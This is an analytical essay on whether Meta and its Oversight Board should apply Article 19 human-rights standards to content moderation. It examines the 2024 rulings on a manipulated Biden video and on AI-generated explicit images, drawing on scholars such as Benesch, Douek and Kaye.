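David Kaye, a former UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, contributed a great deal to the idea of applying Article 19 to platforms. In 2018 he proposed that companies write the principles of human rights law directly into their terms of service. In its two 2024 rulings, the Board quotes his 2019 report to explain why companies must ask the same kind of questions as governments.

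One argument for applying Article 19 to Meta is that its power over speech resembles a government's. *But Facebook's Not a Country* (Benesch, 2020) compares Facebook, which had more than 2.3 billion monthly users, with China, whose censorship system was the closest in scale but had fewer than a billion people online. Mark Zuckerberg once called Facebook "more like a government than a traditional company". Unlike a government, Meta can't jail anyone, and its users can post elsewhere, but it can remove someone from the place where most of their country's political discussion happens.

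If companies need an outside standard, Article 19 is the obvious candidate. Meta can change its own values whenever it likes, but not the treaty that contains Article 19. By 2020, according to Benesch, 173 countries had ratified that treaty, although the United States attached 14 reservations, understandings and declarations.

Article 19 also gives people who disagree a shared vocabulary. A user, a regulator and a lawyer at Meta can argue about whether a removal is "necessary" and mean roughly the same thing. Douek adds that employees can use these terms to challenge decisions inside the company, and a company can use them to resist governments. In 2020 Facebook invoked human rights law when it said it would challenge a Thai order to block a million-member group that criticized the king. Going by the Reuters headline she cites, Facebook had blocked the group anyway.

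The objection that Article 19 doesn't bind companies is weaker for Meta than for most others, because Meta has publicly committed to respecting human rights. However, the UN principles it adopted call only for companies to "respect" those rights. Benesch wants companies to comply with the law outright, which is more than Meta promised.

The most practical benefit of using Article 19 may be that it requires companies to publish clear rules. Benesch argues that a platform's rules can count as "law" under Article 19 if they are public and precise, so companies should publish the detailed manuals their moderators use. Companies reply that abusers would exploit the details. She answers that determined abusers can already find the limits by testing them, and that vague public rules let a company make exceptions without admitting it. The explicit-images case supports her argument, because Meta defined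 "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in internal guidance that victims couldn't read.

### Depart from the standard, but explain why

Kaye did not expect every platform to copy Article 19 into its rules, but he wanted any company whose rules differed from international standards to give a "reasoned explanation" in advance. The Oversight Board cited his guidance when it complained that Meta had not said whether it was "consciously departing" from those standards in its 2020 rule on manipulated media.

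This makes Article 19 a default that a company can depart from if it publicly explains why. For example, a platform for children could ban swearing, and a gardening site could ban politics.

Benesch lists voice, authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity as the five values behind Meta's rules. Voice is "paramount", but Meta restricts it to protect the other four. Authenticity is not among the aims for which Article 19 permits restrictions on speech, so a rule against convincing fakes fits Meta's values better than it fits the treaty. Meta could have said that it would remove some videos that a government would have to allow, because its users want to know what is real. The Board named authenticity among the values that informed its analysis, but did not weigh it against voice.

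It is unclear whether the Board would have accepted this explanation. If any stated reason is enough, Meta can depart from Article 19 whenever it gives one, but if the reason must itself pass the three-part test, Meta has no real freedom to depart from the standard. The Board seems to lean toward the stricter view, because it told Meta to define further harms so that the policy would have a legitimate aim, and did not offer Meta the option of explaining why a private company might not need one.

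### Which parts suit a company?

In the Biden ruling, the Board concedes, citing its earlier *Knin Cartoon* decision, that Meta may remove some content because it is not a state. But the Board does not say which content, and the rest of its analysis would look much the same if Meta were a government. The Board left this concession out when it introduced Article 19 in the explicit-images ruling.

Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, observes that human rights law originally dealt only with relations between states and individuals but has become a relevant framework for businesses too. She calls Kaye's 2018 report a turning point. This is a fair answer to the claim that the law has nothing to do with companies, but someone still has to work out which parts apply to them.

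Benesch does this for each of the grounds on which Article 19 permits restrictions:

- **National security.** A company has no national security to protect, and would intrude on a state's sovereignty by regulating speech on this ground.
- **Public order.** A company may act to prevent severe disruption, such as mass violence.
- **Public health.** This suits platforms well, because both diseases and false claims about them cross borders.
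- **Morals.** Facebook already regulates on this ground by banning nudity. Because moral standards vary so much, she suggests that companies consult local councils of advisers.
- **The rights and reputations of others.** Online speech can easily damage both, but companies could use this ground as a "giant umbrella" for almost any decision.

The Board relied on the rights of others in both 2024 rulings, so Benesch's warning about the umbrella is relevant to them. The Cato Institute has similarly noted that the requirement of a legitimate purpose "may be satisfied in many ways" and that international law recognizes some thirty rights. The result then depends on how each right is weighed against free expression. The Cato writer expected expression to lose "later if not sooner". In the Biden case, however, the Board used Article 19 to argue for fewer removals.

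Even when everyone agrees that a right is at stake, its scope can depend on where someone lives. The Oversight Board cites WITNESS's example of a deepfake showing a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini, which could be particularly harmful in her country but might not be actionable elsewhere. Douek cites a Facebook official's example of an Indian woman who reported a photo of herself in a pool with a man. Both were fully clothed, but somebody had shared the photo with her family and employer to harass her. Article 19 would let Meta protect both women, but it doesn't settle whether one global definition of an intimate image should include these pictures.

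A company also has its own purposes, such as profit, but Article 19 does not permit restricting speech for profit. According to Douek, international law does not give corporations free speech rights as American law does. Yet platforms constantly remove material that a state would have to tolerate, including spam and most nudity. Facebook removed 35.7 million pieces of adult nudity in three months of 2020. If it had to carry all of that, it would be a very different service, and fewer people would probably want to use it.

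ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization that shares the provision's name, offers a sensible compromise. It would let companies adopt stricter rules to suit their editorial choices, but dominant companies such as Meta would have less room to do so and would have to justify more than a small forum would.

The Oversight Board already makes some allowance of this kind without saying so. In May 2024, Meta clarified that its nudity policy covers all "photorealistic imagery", which would include a realistic nude of an adult who doesn't exist. The Board welcomed the change without applying the three-part test. Meta's stated aim was to keep out non-consensual and underage material, which is a good reason to be cautious, but the rule will also remove pictures that violate nobody's rights.

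### A test for one restriction, used on millions of posts

Facebook was restricting more than a million pieces of content a day in 2020, not counting spam, according to Benesch. At that scale, Meta will make mistakes whatever its rules are. Douek therefore argues that the important choice is which mistakes a platform should prefer, and that human rights law offers little help with it because it deals mainly with individual cases.

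Whether Meta should remove the picture of the Indian public figure was an easy question, but nobody at Meta considered it until the Board selected the case. Meta's more important decision was to let software close reports that no one had read. The three-part test does not fit that decision well, because leaving a picture up restricts nobody's speech. The Board had to discuss that decision separately, as a matter of the victim's access to a remedy.

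Article 19 can also permit Meta to remove a post, but it can't require removal. The duty to remove the picture in the Indian case came from Meta's ban on sexualized photoshop, supported by the woman's other rights. The Board's human rights analysis can obscure this because it follows the same three steps whether a user wants a post restored or taken down.

Defenders of the human rights approach can reply that it covers more than individual posts. Barrie Sander's 2020 article includes standards for transparency and oversight as well as for the content of a platform's rules. Transparency and oversight standards are much easier to apply to a whole system. For example, Meta could publish how often it closes reports unread, and no one would have to decide whether each closure was proportionate.

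The Board also considers error rates more than this criticism suggests. It took wrongful removals into account when it chose a narrow presumption about consent over a broad one. But Article 19 does not set an acceptable error rate, and the Board did not propose one.

### What decides each case

Article 19 sometimes permits opposite answers. Dvoskin (2019), in *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation*, gives the example of filters that check material before it appears online. According to Douek's account of the comparison, the European Union's highest court has held that European law allows such filters and may sometimes require them, whereas the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint. Dvoskin concludes that Article 19 is compatible with both systems and doesn't determine which one to choose. This matters for image banks like the one that removed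 the American picture, since they also use software to block material without a new human decision.

The UN's interpretation of Article 19 has shifted too. In 1996, Douek notes, the Human Rights Committee found that France had not violated Article 19 by convicting an academic who denied the Holocaust. In 2011 the Committee rejected laws that punish opinions about historical facts, in paragraph 49 of General Comment 34, which the Board cites in the Biden ruling. Yet Facebook banned Holocaust denial in 2020, after years of public pressure. If Meta had to follow paragraph 49 exactly as a state does, it would need another justification for that ban, such as preventing hatred of Jews.

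The table below applies the three-part test to removing the Biden video and the explicit images. It separates the treaty's requirements from the facts and judgments needed to apply them.

| Treaty text | Biden video: facts | Biden video: judgment | Explicit images: facts | Explicit images: judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality: the restriction must be "provided by law" | Meta's manipulated-media rule did not cover this kind of edit | Whether doctored footage turns a criminal allegation into a banned personal attack | Meta banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop" without publicly defining it | The two users should have understood the phrase anyway |
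| Legitimate aim: it must protect a listed interest, such as the rights or reputations of others | The clip could damage Biden's reputation or mislead voters about him | How close the link to voting must be | The images harm victims' health and mostly target women | Privacy includes control over how others create one's image |
| Necessity: it must be "necessary" for that aim | A label would prevent most of the harm | Any remaining deception is an acceptable price for political speech | People's viewing of the images does harm even if they know they are fake | That harm outweighs the poster's wish to entertain |

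The treaty text is the same in both cases, so the different results must come from the facts and judgments. Even the requirement to use the least intrusive measure comes from General Comment 34, not the treaty itself.

The treaty text does rule out some answers. Falsehood is not a permitted ground for restricting speech, and Douek, despite her doubts, agrees with the Board on this. Article 19's legality test also requires rules to be clear, though it does not settle how clear. That test comes close to deciding the Biden case, since Meta could not fairly remove the clip under a manipulated-media rule that did not cover it. The Board criticized the wording of the rules in both cases, yet it approved removing the Indian picture under a phrase it found unclear to users generally.

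In the Biden case, the Board's members disagreed about the spirit of Meta's manipulated-media rule and the meaning of its bullying rule, and Article 19 could settle neither question. They also disagreed about whether milder measures would prevent the harm, which is mainly a factual question. Only the minority's claim that the video was "not protected speech" was directly about the reach of Article 19, and the treaty text gives that claim little support.

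The published decision in the explicit-images case records no dissent, although the rule was vague and the Board had to read privacy broadly. Members presumably found the harm obvious. But they split three ways over what Meta should do with the Scottish councillor's deepfake if it were not hate speech.

Judges also disagree about constitutions, so divided votes don't prove that a standard is useless. Douek suggests a better test, which is whether human rights law would make a platform's lawyer adopt a policy the company would otherwise have rejected.

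Article 19 did not change what happened to any of the three posts in the 2024 rulings. The Board agreed with Meta that the Biden clip should stay up under the existing rules. Meta had already removed the picture of the American woman, and it removed the one of the Indian woman after the Board selected the case but before the Board applied the three-part test. Meta defended both removals by weighing its own values of safety, privacy, dignity and voice.

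Article 19 may have had more influence on policy. The Board used it to argue for labels over removal, and Meta later ended removals under its old rule. But Meta had told the Board before the ruling that it planned to update the rule after a policy review in 2023, so outsiders can't tell how much the Board changed the result.

The standard is still worth keeping because it requires Meta to state an aim and defend its choice of remedy. But the Board should be more open about how much its decisions depend on considerations outside Article 19. For example, its members can't settle a disagreement about whether labels work by citing General Comment 34.

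Article 19 could help more if the Board did more to make companies find out whether a restriction achieves its purpose. Benesch endorses the legal scholar Evelyn Mary Aswad's argument that the necessity requirement obliges companies to do this, and adds that they would have to share their findings to show that they had complied. In the Biden case, the Board asked only for a count of labels. It could also have asked whether people who saw the labels still believed the videos.

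### Whose expression is an AI image?

In the explicit-images ruling, the Oversight Board starts from Article 19's broad protection of expression and then considers whether Meta may restrict the posts. The Board assumes, without examining the question, that a picture generated by software is the expression of the user who posted it, or at least that the act of posting it is.

It is reasonable to assume that posting an AI-generated image counts as expression under Article 19, which protects sharing and receiving information of all kinds, including pictures the person sharing them didn't make. The user in the American case may not have made the image, since someone else had already posted an identical one. But that user still expressed something by choosing the picture, naming the woman in the caption and posting it to a group, however little skill the picture required.

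If AI output had no protection under Article 19, Meta could delete an AI-generated political cartoon without giving a reason, while the same cartoon drawn by hand would be protected. That would bring back the distinction between AI and other methods that the Board rejected in the Biden case.

The assumption did not affect the result for the explicit images. The Board treated the posts as protected expression and still found their removal justified, so giving them less protection would only have made removal easier to defend.

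The person running an account that automatically generates and posts hundreds of videos a day might not have seen a particular video, so it would be strange to treat that video as their opinion. Viewers could still have an interest in watching it, since the right to receive information doesn't depend on whether anyone chose each item. But if Meta stopped recommending the videos, the account holder would have a weaker complaint than someone who had made or selected a video to say something.
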